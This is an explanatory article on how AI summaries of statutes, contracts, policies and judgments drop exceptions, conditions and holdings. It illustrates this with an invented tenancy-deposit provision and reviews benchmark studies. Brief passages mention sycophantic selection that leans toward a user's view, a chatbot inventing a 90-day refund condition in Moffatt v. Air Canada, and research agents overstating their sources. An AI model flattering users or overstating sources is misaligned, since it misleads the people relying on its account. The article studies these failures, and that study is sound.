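# Do AI summaries of laws, contracts, policies and court decisions keep the exceptions?

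## What rules, exceptions and holdings are, and how a summary can change them

An AI summary of a legal text is a shorter version written by a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce language. People now read AI summaries of statutes, regulations, contracts, company policies and court judgments. These are all rule-bearing documents because they set out what people must, may or must not do, or decide how such a text applies. Every summary leaves something out. This matters more for a rule than for a news story, where the reader mostly loses detail, because the words left out of a rule may be the ones that decide the reader's own case.

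Take an invented provision:

> A landlord must return a tenant's deposit within 30 days of the end of the tenancy, unless the tenant owes rent and the landlord has given the tenant written notice of the debt. This section does not apply to holiday lets.

The opening words are the general rule. The words after "unless" are an exception, which is a provision that removes some cases from a general rule (lawyers also call it a carve-out). The sentence on holiday lets is also an exception, and it removes a whole class of property. The rent exception contains a condition, since it applies only if there is a debt and the landlord has given notice. Lawyers have many names for such limiting words. Here, "qualification" covers all of them, including the 30-day limit and any definition of "tenant" or "deposit".

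Let H mean that the property is a holiday let, R that the tenant owes rent, and N that the landlord has given written notice. Then the landlord has the duty if and only if

**not H and not (R and N)**

Changing any one of the letters can change the outcome. Suppose two tenants in ordinary flats each owe a month's rent, and one was told about it by letter and the other only in person. Only N differs, and only the tenant without a letter can insist on getting the deposit back within 30 days. If both got the letter but one has since paid the rent, only R differs, and only the tenant who paid can insist on the 30 days. A tenant who owes nothing would lose the protection by renting a beach cottage for a week instead of a flat, because H would then be true, and that rules out the protection whatever R and N are.

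Now imagine 100 tenants whose tenancies have just ended. Of these, 70 owe nothing, 12 owe rent and had notice, 8 owe rent and had no notice, and 10 were in holiday lets (and, to keep the count simple, owe nothing). The duty holds for the 70 and the 8, so for 78 people. Two short summaries compare with the provision like this:

| Tenants | Number | Does the duty hold? | "Landlords must return deposits within 30 days" | "… unless the tenant owes rent" |
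|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owe nothing | 70 | Yes | Right | Right |
| Owe rent, had notice | 12 | No | Wrong | Right |
| Owe rent, no notice | 8 | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| Holiday lets | 10 | No | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Wrong in total** | | | **22** | **18** |

The summary with only the rule is right for 78 of the 100 people and wrong for the 22 covered by the exceptions. In ordinary lets, it is right for every tenant who owes nothing and wrong for 12 of the 20 who owe rent. In holiday lets, it is wrong for everyone.

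Adding "unless the tenant owes rent" corrects 12 answers but makes 8 others wrong, so the total number of errors falls from 22 to 18. With the bare rule, all 22 errors lead tenants to expect money by a date that does not bind their landlord. With half the exception, 8 tenants who do have a right to the deposit would conclude that they have none, and may never ask for it.

### Where exceptions sit in a text

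Drafters deliberately put the rule before its exceptions. *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), a guide from the US House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose attorneys draft bills for the House, gives a template for a bill that starts with the general rule, which is to "state the main message". Exceptions follow, then special rules for people to whom the message applies differently, then transitional rules, with definitions near the end. So the main message is usually a complete sentence that makes sense alone, and someone who stops there has no sign that anything is missing.

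The same office advises against opening a bill with a statement of purpose that merely summarises it. The statement is redundant at best, and if it differs from the operative text, it is hard to predict how a court will treat the difference.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Law* that some statutes build a rule from nested conditions and exceptions, and that some contracts spread obligations, conditions and remedies across distant clauses. A program that reads such a contract passage by passage can miss how those clauses are connected.

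Defeasible deontic logic, a notation for legal rules, makes the damage easy to see. As Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, describe it, each rule has premises and a conclusion, and the conclusion can be an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. Where two rules conflict, a "superiority relation" fixes which one wins. Leaving holiday lets aside, the deposit provision becomes:

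1. The tenancy has ended ⇒ the landlord is under an obligation to return the deposit.
2. The tenancy has ended, the tenant owes rent, the landlord has given notice ⇒ the landlord has permission not to return it.
3. Where both apply, rule 2 defeats rule 1.

Delete rule 2 and nothing looks broken. Rule 1 is still well formed, and it now governs everybody.

Horner and colleagues had language models translate part of an Australian telecommunications code into this notation. One common error was to give a rule too many premises, too few, or the wrong ones. They also show an incomplete translation of a passage on when a phone company may close a customer's complaint. It lists four exceptions that allow closing a complaint but omits the general rule against it. Translating a rule into logic differs from summarising it, but both require the model to keep every premise.

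### What a court decided, and what else is in the judgment

Much of the text of a judgment is not the court's decision. Suppose a landlord, Lowe, told a tenant, Reid, about unpaid rent by text message and then kept the deposit. The case reaches an appeal court, which writes:

> Mr Lowe submits that a text message is written notice. The trial judge agreed, but we do not. Written notice means a document addressed to the tenant, and a text message is not a document. Mr Lowe must return the deposit. A letter attached to an email might well be enough, but nobody sent one.

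The holding, the court's decision on the legal question before it, is that a text message is not written notice under this provision. Lowe argued that it is, and the trial judge agreed. The sentence about email is a passing remark, which lawyers call a dictum (plural dicta).

*Defining Dicta* (Abramowicz and Stearns, 2004) gives a stricter test. A proposition is part of the holding if the court actually decided it and if it lies on the court's chosen path of reasoning, rests on the facts of the case, and leads to the judgment. Everything else is dicta. The email remark is dicta because the case involved no email. The distinction matters because courts must follow the holdings of earlier cases but don't have to follow the dicta. Abramowicz and Stearns also complain that the legal system never developed good definitions of either term, so even lawyers will disagree in hard cases about where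 the holding ends.

A summary can reverse the holding even in a simple case like Lowe. "The court accepted a text message as written notice" takes all its words from the judgment's subject matter, but it gives Lowe's losing argument as the result. The error also affects tenants other than Reid. If 5 of the 12 tenants who "had notice" had it only by text, the holding raises the number of tenants whose deposits are due from 78 to 83. A reader of the reversed summary would wrongly conclude that those 5 deposits are not due.

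Something close to this appears in *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of test questions that researchers built from Korean court decisions. In one real case the Supreme Court held a mortgage contract void because a party lacked the mental capacity to make it, rejected the appeal court's reasoning and sent the case back. The test included a false summary in which the Supreme Court upheld the lower court. A.X 3.1 Light, the lowest-scoring of the 13 models, accepted that summary as true. (The models judged ready-made summaries here. They did not write them.)

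### Six kinds of change

With the provision and the judgment in hand, the main ways in which a summary can change a rule are these:

- Dropped exception: "Except for holiday lets, landlords must return deposits within 30 days." The exception for rent and notice has gone.
- Dropped condition: "Landlords must return deposits within 30 days unless the tenant owes rent." The exception is there, without the notice that it depends on.
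- Widened scope: "Anyone who takes a deposit must return it within 30 days." The rule now reaches hotels and car-hire firms.
- Changed normative force: "Landlords should return deposits within 30 days." A duty has become advice.
- Reversed holding: "The court accepted a text message as written notice."
- Selection that favours one side: "A landlord need not return the deposit within 30 days to a tenant who owes rent and has had written notice." This is true, and 78 tenants would not learn from it that they have a right.

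These kinds of change overlap. A summary that loses the sentence on holiday lets both drops an exception and widens the scope. They are still worth separating, because a dropped exception may come from a missing clause and a widened scope from a looser word. Normative force, meaning whether a provision obliges, permits, forbids or only recommends, can depend on a single verb. In the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's conventions, "shall" marks a required act, "may" a permitted one, and "may not" a forbidden one.

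Selection differs from the other changes because every sentence in the summary can still be true. A model may select material this way because space is short, or because it leans towards the view the user has shown, a tendency called sycophancy.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Researchers who study summaries separate two qualities. Faithfulness asks whether the source supports everything in the summary. Completeness asks whether the summary contains what the reader needs from the source. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, turn both into fractions:

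faithfulness = sentences without a factual error ÷ all sentences in the summary

completeness = key facts that the summary conveys ÷ all key facts in the source

A key fact is a short statement of one essential piece of information. In Song and colleagues' example, one of the summary's three sentences is correct, so its faithfulness is 33%, and it includes three of the four key facts, so its completeness is 75%.

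The deposit provision contains three key facts: the 30-day duty, the exception for rent with notice, and the exclusion of holiday lets. The one-sentence summary "Landlords must return deposits within 30 days" includes only the first, so its completeness is 33%. If a checker accepts the sentence as a fair shortening, its faithfulness is 100%. A summary that gave the three facts in three sentences and added an invented fourth, such as "Landlords who return deposits late owe interest", would score 100% for completeness and 75% for faithfulness.

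A checker could reasonably accept or reject the bare rule. Its words appear almost unchanged in the source, but a tenant will read it as a claim about all landlords, which is false. In practice, checking tends to be lenient. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, used a model to give human raters a tentative verdict on each sentence. They instructed the model that a sentence stays factually consistent even if it omits some or all specific details, which can easily include an exception.

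The same study shows that summaries can score high on faithfulness and still omit more than half of the facts judged essential. Min and colleagues asked models to summarise news, government reports, medical papers and conversations, without telling them what to keep. English summaries by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, averaged 87% for faithfulness and 52.5% for completeness. On government reports, the documents in the set most like law, the averages were 87% and 43%. The 43% doesn't measure how often summaries keep exceptions, because a short summary has to leave out some key facts and models helped to draw up the lists of facts.

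Newer models also have trouble detecting such gaps. *TriBench-Ko* defines omission as leaving out legally essential material while adding nothing false. It scores models from 0 to 1 on how well they tell sound statements from flawed ones, and random guessing would score about 0.5 at most. GPT-5.4 scored 0.933 when the flaw was an invention and 0.533 when it was an omission; the average for omissions across all 13 models was 0.450. These figures are based on 180 judgments and combine summaries with three other tasks, one of which, picking out relevant precedents, was much harder than the rest. In the mortgage case, which did involve a summary, Qwen3.5-9B passed a version that gave the right outcome but left out the Supreme Court's answer to the lower court and the evidence on capacity, omissions a reader could hardly have noticed without the judgment.

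Sun and colleagues reject any single checklist for summaries because a summary of a case may need the facts, the holding and the procedural history, while one of a contract or a bill may need obligations, exceptions or proposed changes. For EU legislation, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses a prompt that lists what to include: the type of instrument and its legal basis, its scope, the main obligations, prohibitions and entitlements, the defined terms, and the dates with any transitional provisions. The prompt also includes an instruction not to present as an obligation anything that appears only in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give a law's reasons. A summary of the deposit provision written to this prompt should mention the holiday lets as part of the scope. It would include the exception for rent with notice only if the model treated that exception as part of the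 main obligations.

### How a model writes a summary

A language model learns statistical patterns from text and uses them to predict a likely continuation of whatever it receives. Given a document and an instruction to summarize it, the model produces the summary piece by piece, with each piece depending on the document and the words so far. Newer "reasoning" models first work through intermediate steps, where they can check a draft. Ordinary generation doesn't fill in separate fields for H, R and N, so whether the notice condition survives depends on how probable the model makes the words that would express it.

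*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested what models keep as summaries get shorter. Thirteen models, none newer than 2024, summarised technical texts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, and the researchers checked which questions could still be answered from each summary. In summaries of clinical trials, the study's focus and the condition being treated appeared even at 10 words, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly at 100 words or more. None of the texts was legal, but this pattern is worrying for exceptions, which tend to be specific and technical.

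The models were very consistent in these choices, but the choices had little to do with what experts wanted. The rank correlation between the models' priorities and the experts' ratings averaged 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. A baseline that picked text at random reached 0.22. Although the experts agreed only partly with each other (0.46 for the trials), all three physicians gave the significant statistical results the top importance rating of 5. The priority of those results in the models' summaries corresponded to 2.5 on the same scale.

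## How exceptions drop out of statutes, contracts and policies

Summaries of clinical trials are only indirect evidence about summaries of law, but a study from Vietnam, *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (Le, 2026), counted lost exceptions directly. Le had four models explain 60 articles of legislation, 20 each from the Penal Code, the Civil Code and the Land Law. Le picked difficult articles, which had several exceptions and conditions, abstract terms, or steps that a reader must take in order. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-1, all from 2024 or earlier and since replaced. Each model was given one article at a time and told to explain it in simple terms for a layperson, with a practical example. Each explained every article twice, for a total of 480 outputs, or 120 per model.

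Law students then searched the outputs for nine types of error. One type, "Omission of Exceptions", covers any failure to mention exceptions or limitations. Two members of a team of five read each output independently. Their agreement was 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The team settled remaining differences in a group session.

| Error type | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Grok-1 |
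|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission of core elements | 31 | 28 | 21 | 0 |
| **Omission of exceptions** | **22** | **19** | **23** | **21** |
| Hallucination | 11 | 23 | 9 | 28 |
| Misinterpretation | 23 | 41 | 34 | 0 |
| Oversimplification | 48 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| Cross-reference failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal contradiction | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Irrelevant example | 4 | 13 | 18 | 22 |
| Incorrect example | 29 | 39 | 24 | 18 |
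| Total | 168 | 196 | 141 | 89 |

The outputs omitted 85 exceptions in total. If no output omitted more than one, about 18% of the outputs omitted an exception. The rate could be higher for articles that contain an exception, but Le doesn't say how many do.

The number of lost exceptions also varies surprisingly little between models. Every model lost between 19 and 23, while oversimplifications ranged from 0 to 48 and misinterpretations from 0 to 41. Perhaps the cause is in the articles themselves, and all the models omit the same awkward exceptions. Checking that would require results for each article.

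Nearly a quarter of Grok-1's 89 errors in the table are omitted exceptions, although Le calls it the safest of the four and describes its failures as almost exclusively bad examples.

GPT-4o's most common error was oversimplification, with 48 cases. Le describes how the model reduced rules with several conditions to misleading maxims. This is hard to distinguish from dropping an exception, so some of the 48 may be lost exceptions, and the count of 22 lost exceptions may be too low.

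Claude 3 Opus had the highest score for legal accuracy, 4.71 out of 5, but also the most errors. The accuracy score is a weighted average of fidelity to the core rule (40%), completeness (30%), clarity (20%) and the relevance of the example (10%). An explanation that loses only one point, for completeness, still scores 4.7. According to Le, Claude 3 Opus handled the simple parts of an article well but failed on the hardest parts, a difference that an average hides.

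The students were not practising lawyers, and the 60 articles were chosen for their difficulty, so they can't show how often summaries of ordinary legislation omit exceptions. The counts also don't show why the exceptions went missing. Le's models were given the whole article, but someone who asks about a 90-page contract or a whole state code may be using a system that loses the exception well before the model writes its answer.

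### Passages that never reach the model

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which splits a long document into passages, compares each one with the user's question, and gives the model only the few that match best. If the sentence on holiday lets ends up in a different passage from the 30-day duty, a question about getting a deposit back may well retrieve only the duty. The model can then summarise its input accurately and still give the holidaymaker the wrong answer.

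*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) measured how often retrieval systems find the definition needed to answer a question. In tests on a collection of 510 commercial contracts, only 29% to 44% of the sets of passages the systems returned included that definition.

One of the contracts is a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. A separate clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks, but doesn't indicate that the word has this narrow meaning. When asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6-terra, a 2026 model, answered wrongly from the reporting clause alone and correctly once it had the definition.

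Wu and Xiao estimate that GPT-5.6-terra would get 13% of their 6,529 contract questions wrong without the definitions. On a sample of 1,500 with extra weight on hard questions, it got 320 wrong. Adding the definitions corrected 163 of those but turned 83 right answers wrong, so the error rate fell only from 21% to 16%. Some definitions depend on another part of the contract, in one case a redacted exhibit. Faulty questions and plain mistakes by the model probably account for some of the remaining errors, but the study can't separate these causes.

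The effect is clearer in a test with vocabularies that the researchers invented for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Without definitions, GPT-6-astra, a newer model, got 36.5% of the questions wrong when the source had redefined a common word, and 4.2% when the word kept its usual meaning. Asking again is a poor safeguard, because models can repeat their errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 229 wrong answers in this test, and on 93 of those questions it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying its errors on redefined words. A system that fetches a definition only when the model seems unsure would therefore miss many of the cases that need one.

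A model drafted both these multiple-choice questions and their answer keys. One of the researchers checked 27 of the questions, mostly ones on which two checking models had disagreed, and found 14 invalid or poorly supported by the source. Adding definitions also barely changed the scores on two standard contract tests. So there is good evidence that retrieval misses definitions and that this causes errors, but no measure of how often it leads to a faulty summary. If the whole contract fits into the model's input, no text has to be left out at this step.

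### Cross-references

A model can receive a clause and still lose its connection to another clause. This is visible when models translate legal text into logic. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes a rule under which a phone company may close a complaint with the customer's consent, or if the company has complied with paragraphs (c), (d) or (e). The models correctly made "has complied with paragraph (c)" a premise of the rule, but they never used that premise when they translated paragraph (c). As a result, no facts could make the premise true, and no company could close a complaint on that ground even though the translated rule still included it. A more elaborate prompting method didn't fix the problem.

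A summary can lose an exception in the same way by keeping the words "unless section 12 applies" but leaving out what section 12 provides. It is uncertain whether summaries often do this. Le had an error type for it and recorded no cases for any model, but those zeros are hard to interpret because the models received one article at a time and Le doesn't explain the result. Lost cross-references are therefore a plausible explanation for missing exceptions in summaries, with some support from a related task.

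### Simplifying state codes with AI

Some governments want AI to shorten the law itself. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) reports that Ohio has claimed to eliminate 5 million words, a third of its state code, using a tool marketed by Deloitte. Hariri and Ho built a test at Stanford, called LaborBench, to find out whether models understand statutes well enough for such work.

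The test uses unemployment insurance, which American states pay to people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. Each state has its own statute, loosely based on a federal model. Every year a small team of lawyers at the US Department of Labor takes about six months to compile some 200 pages of tables comparing these statutes. Hariri and Ho turned the 2023 tables into 3,700 questions with answers. They tested five models from 2024 on the yes/no questions: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3.

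Without retrieval, the tested models averaged 54% accuracy, hardly better than a coin toss. Given the best-matching sections of state law, they averaged 66%, and the best combination of model and retrieval method reached 72%.

Poor retrieval explains only part of this. In a hand check of 30 outputs, the system retrieved the right section 93% of the time. But even when the model also cited the right section, its answer was correct only 79% of the time (based on about 22 outputs). The answer to one question depended on whether Colorado defines "employer" differently from federal law. Both statutes set the threshold at 20 days of employment, with each day in a different week. Gemini read Colorado's threshold as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks, so it found a difference that doesn't exist.

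Hariri and Ho conclude that such models can help with preliminary research but fall far short of the promise that AI could simplify a code from start to finish. Their questions don't single out exceptions, and no model in the study wrote a summary or a simplified statute. Still, a model that misreads a threshold this often is poorly equipped to identify which words of a statute a summary or simplified version can safely leave out.

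*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested three specialised tools on 1,647 of the yes/no questions. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's AI survey tool scored 58% and Lexis+ AI 64%. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to strip most of the context from their questions. STARA, a research system from the same Stanford group, scored 83%. Before its model reads a provision, STARA attaches the relevant definitions, cross-references and parent provisions, which ordinary splitting tends to separate from it.

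Afane and colleagues list misreading statutory exceptions among the errors that persisted in all the systems, though the accuracy scores don't separate exceptions from other provisions. STARA also omitted a time limit from one answer. It answered that Michigan "uses a weekly wage method" to calculate benefits, but the text it quoted in support limited that rule to benefit years beginning before October 2000. However, the question didn't specify whether an expired rule should count.

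The government's lawyers had also left out exceptions. Of STARA's 181 apparent false alarms, 135 were real provisions missing from the official tables, and the largest group concerned waivers, which are exceptions to the duty to repay benefits paid by mistake. For California, the tables listed only a waiver for financial hardship. The statute also allows a waiver when the person was not at fault and recovery would be unfair, or when the employer induced or coerced the overpayment. Counting the 135 as correct raises STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not check the commercial tools' answers as fully, so 83% is the fairer figure for comparing STARA with those tools.

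### Choosing what seems central

A model that has the whole document and follows every reference still has to select what to mention. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, tested how this selection affects small details in very long texts. They divided 16 recent novels into passages and sorted the facts in each passage into themes, supporting points and fine details. Six models from 2024 then received whole novels, averaging about 100,000 tokens (word fragments), and wrote summaries in answer to 814 questions about particular passages.

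On analytical questions, the summaries included 76% to 90% of the themes, depending on the model and where the passage was in the book. They included 43% to 54% of the supporting points and 11% to 27% of the fine details. They did somewhat better on questions about the plot, but still included at most 38% of the details.

Summaries were also more likely to miss facts from the middle of the book, between 20% and 80% of the way through, a pattern researchers call "lost in the middle". The share of fine details included was up to 10 percentage points lower there than at the beginning or end. Larger models included more facts at every level of detail, but their coverage fell about as much in the middle as smaller models' did.

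Under this scheme, an exception seems to count as a fine detail, because it qualifies a more general statement. Most exceptions in a long statute also sit in the middle, next to the rules they limit, while definitions placed near the end might be dropped less often. But this is an argument by analogy with novels, which have no operative provisions, and a model may keep the word "unless" in a contract more reliably than the colour of a character's coat. There is strong evidence that the models tested favour the general over the specific, and it is plausible that this extends to legal exceptions.

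In the same study, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained to reason step by step included 7 percentage points fewer of the facts than the ordinary version, but its sentences were correct 13 points more often. If newer reasoning models behave similarly, their summaries would contain fewer false statements and omit more facts, though a single pair of models is weak evidence for that.

### Cutting to length

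A word limit seems the most obvious reason exceptions drop out. In the deposit provision from the previous section, the general rule takes 16 words and the exceptions take 25. A 20-word summary could include the whole rule but would have only four words left for the exceptions.

A summary can keep the exceptions even with a word limit. "Landlords must return deposits within 30 days, except for holiday lets or rent arrears notified in writing" has 17 words and keeps both exceptions, including the notice condition. A short summary loses an exception when the model uses the words for something else.

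The experiments are consistent with this, although their results seem to conflict. In the study of scientific summaries at fixed lengths, technical details appeared mainly in the longer ones. Deng and colleagues found practically no correlation between a summary's length and the share of facts it included (coefficients between −0.09 and 0.02). The results probably differ because the first study set the lengths, whereas Deng and colleagues compared summaries of whatever length the models produced. A tight limit forces a model to leave out details, but a model that writes at length without being told to may be elaborating on the main point. A long summary may therefore still omit the exceptions. Length probably affects whether exceptions are kept, but neither study used legal text, so the effect remains unmeasured.

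### Tests of 2026 models

Insurance policies are a natural place to look for newer evidence, because they consist so largely of exclusions and exceptions to exclusions. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, wrote a synthetic construction policy modelled on London market clauses. Its layers run as follows:

1. The insurer never pays to repair the defective part itself.
2. It does pay for other property that the defect damages.
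3. It does not pay for property that builders damage only to reach the defect.
4. On projects of £100 million or more, it pays for that access damage after all.
5. That extra cover does not extend to defects in the design.
6. On projects of £500 million or more, it does.

The models received the full policy wording and the facts of a claim, then decided whether the policy covered it. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 got 56 of 58 claims right. One of its errors was on a claim for access damage from a design defect on a project of exactly £500 million, which the sixth layer covers. In April, on an enlarged set of 74 claims, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 got every claim right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got two wrong, and GPT-4.1-mini, an older and cheaper model, got nine wrong.

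The models made a few errors again on twenty harder claims. Claude Opus 4.7 got 18 right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 19, and GPT-5.4 got 19 at its default setting and 20 when set to reason first. The three configurations that made errors all got the same claim wrong, which was for access damage on a £200 million project where the defect had not caused any failure. The project was large enough for the extra cover, but the claim failed at an earlier layer.

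Aethis, the company behind the study, has a competing rules engine to promote, so its rivals' near-perfect scores are more believable. The lead author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance claims and their correct answers, and no insurance professional checked them.

Applying an exception to a given claim is also easier in one respect than summarising the policy. The facts of the claim show the model which of the six layers matter, but someone asking for a summary has usually given no facts, so the model must decide which layers to mention. Still, these results suggest that when a strong 2026 model drops an exception from a short document, the cause is more likely to be its choice of what to include than an inability to follow the exception. With a long document, missing text is another possible cause.

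Outside insurance, recent tests don't measure exceptions separately. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) covers summarising privacy policies, among other tasks, and finds that language models give more comprehensive results than older specialised tools. Its main figures are for labelling who collects data and who receives it, where the models found about 71% of what human annotators had marked. That is weak evidence of whether a summary would keep the exception in a clause such as "we do not share your data except with our partners". In *Decode the Law*, Rabbani, Roy and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 6,000 pairs of legal passages and simplified versions, and scored models on similarity to a reference text, simplification and invented content. A dropped exception can lower these scores, but a low score doesn't show that an exception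 was dropped. How newer models handle exceptions in terms of service and regulations is an open question.

### A misstated condition in court

A company can be liable for an error about one condition in its policy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the error concerned Air Canada's reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The policy on the airline's website did not allow requests for these fares after the travel was complete.

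After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused. The chatbot had replaced the rule that customers must apply before travelling with an invented 90-day deadline, which made its answer look more trustworthy than if it had only left the rule out.

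Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so the case is not evidence about language models, but the legal reasoning doesn't depend on the kind of chatbot. The airline argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chatbot's reply. He found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

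Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's reply linked to the page with the correct condition. Rivers saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

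## How rewording widens a rule or changes its force

A summary can include a provision but change its meaning. For example, a summary might give the deposit rule as "Tenants get their deposits back within 30 days of moving out," when the provision counts the 30 days from the end of the tenancy, which may come weeks later. The provision also places a duty on the landlord, while the summary only describes what happens to tenants, so a reader would not learn that a landlord who pays late has broken the law.

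The most direct evidence on this kind of rewording comes from summaries of scientific papers. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Four of the models were in wide use in January 2024 and six in March 2025, and newer versions have since replaced them. Of the summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts (the short overviews at the start of papers) and 600 were of full medical articles.

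Peters and Chin-Yee looked for overgeneralisation, where a statement in the summary covers more cases than the source's statement does. They searched statements of results for three signs:

- Generics: statements about a whole category with no "some", "many" or "75%", such as "parental warmth is protective".
- Present tense: "reduces" extends to people today a finding that "reduced" limits to the people studied.
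- Recommendations: the source describes a result, and the summary tells readers to act on it.

One trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period.

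The test is strict. In another of the listed examples, DeepSeek's summary of a weight-loss surgery study keeps the patients, the comparison and the result, and differs mainly in changing "was associated" to "is associated". Peters and Chin-Yee also checked only whether a broader claim went beyond the source, not whether it was true.

### Results by model

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already showed at least one of the signs. The models' summaries of the same 100 abstracts compare as follows (a dash means that the model did not get that prompt):

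| Model | Simple prompt | "Step by step" prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The changes ran almost entirely in one direction. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o widened the conclusions of 48 abstracts and narrowed those of 3.

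Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. With the simple prompt, that trend comes from ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. The other four newer models scored between 31 and 46, below GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2. They also report no significant difference between the Claude models and the original abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40, twice the originals' 20 and almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 41, which was significantly different from the originals. So Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably widened some claims too.

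A model's temperature, which sets how varied its output is, also mattered. Where the researchers could control it, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. Many chat websites don't let users change this setting.

Specialists also summarized the 100 full articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which covers medical research for expert readers. Their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. For GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek together, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high as for the specialists. The study's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread. Odds are the share of summaries with a broad conclusion divided by the share without one. If 40% of the specialists' summaries had a broad conclusion, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 76% of the models' summaries had one, which is not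 quite twice the share.

The gap also varied greatly between models, from about twice the odds for GPT-4 Turbo in one of its tests to 29 times the odds for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude models. It also set a demanding standard, because specialists wrote the human summaries for other specialists, and press officers might well have done worse.

### Asking for accuracy

The accuracy prompt included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing", yet across the models the odds of a broad conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with the simple prompt. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with its count falling from 31 to 24.

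Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they have not tested this. An instruction to avoid inaccuracies also doesn't specify that a broader claim counts as one. That could explain why the prompt didn't help, but not why it made the summaries worse.

### Newer models

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested two later models, though not on summaries. They asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 how widely 18 research conclusions applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". ChatGPT-5 rated conclusions phrased as generics 0.25 points broader than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated them 0.53 points broader. Psychologists rated them 0.32 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points narrower.

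The researchers also asked people and models directly for the best wording for a typical positive result. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", in 52% of its answers, while only 6% of people chose it. Most people preferred "this study suggests", as did DeepSeek. The gap between laypeople and researchers also matters, because a specialist may read unstated reservations into a sentence that sounds universal to everyone else, and lawyers and tenants may differ in the same way.

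More recent evidence comes from research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measured how often the main conclusions of such reports went materially beyond the documents they cited. On one set of research questions, the share was 27% for GPT Sol 5.6, 29% for GPT Luna 5.6, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Widened scope was one of three recurring patterns, but the scores don't separate the three. A language model produced the scores, and a human annotator agreed with only 62% of its warnings.

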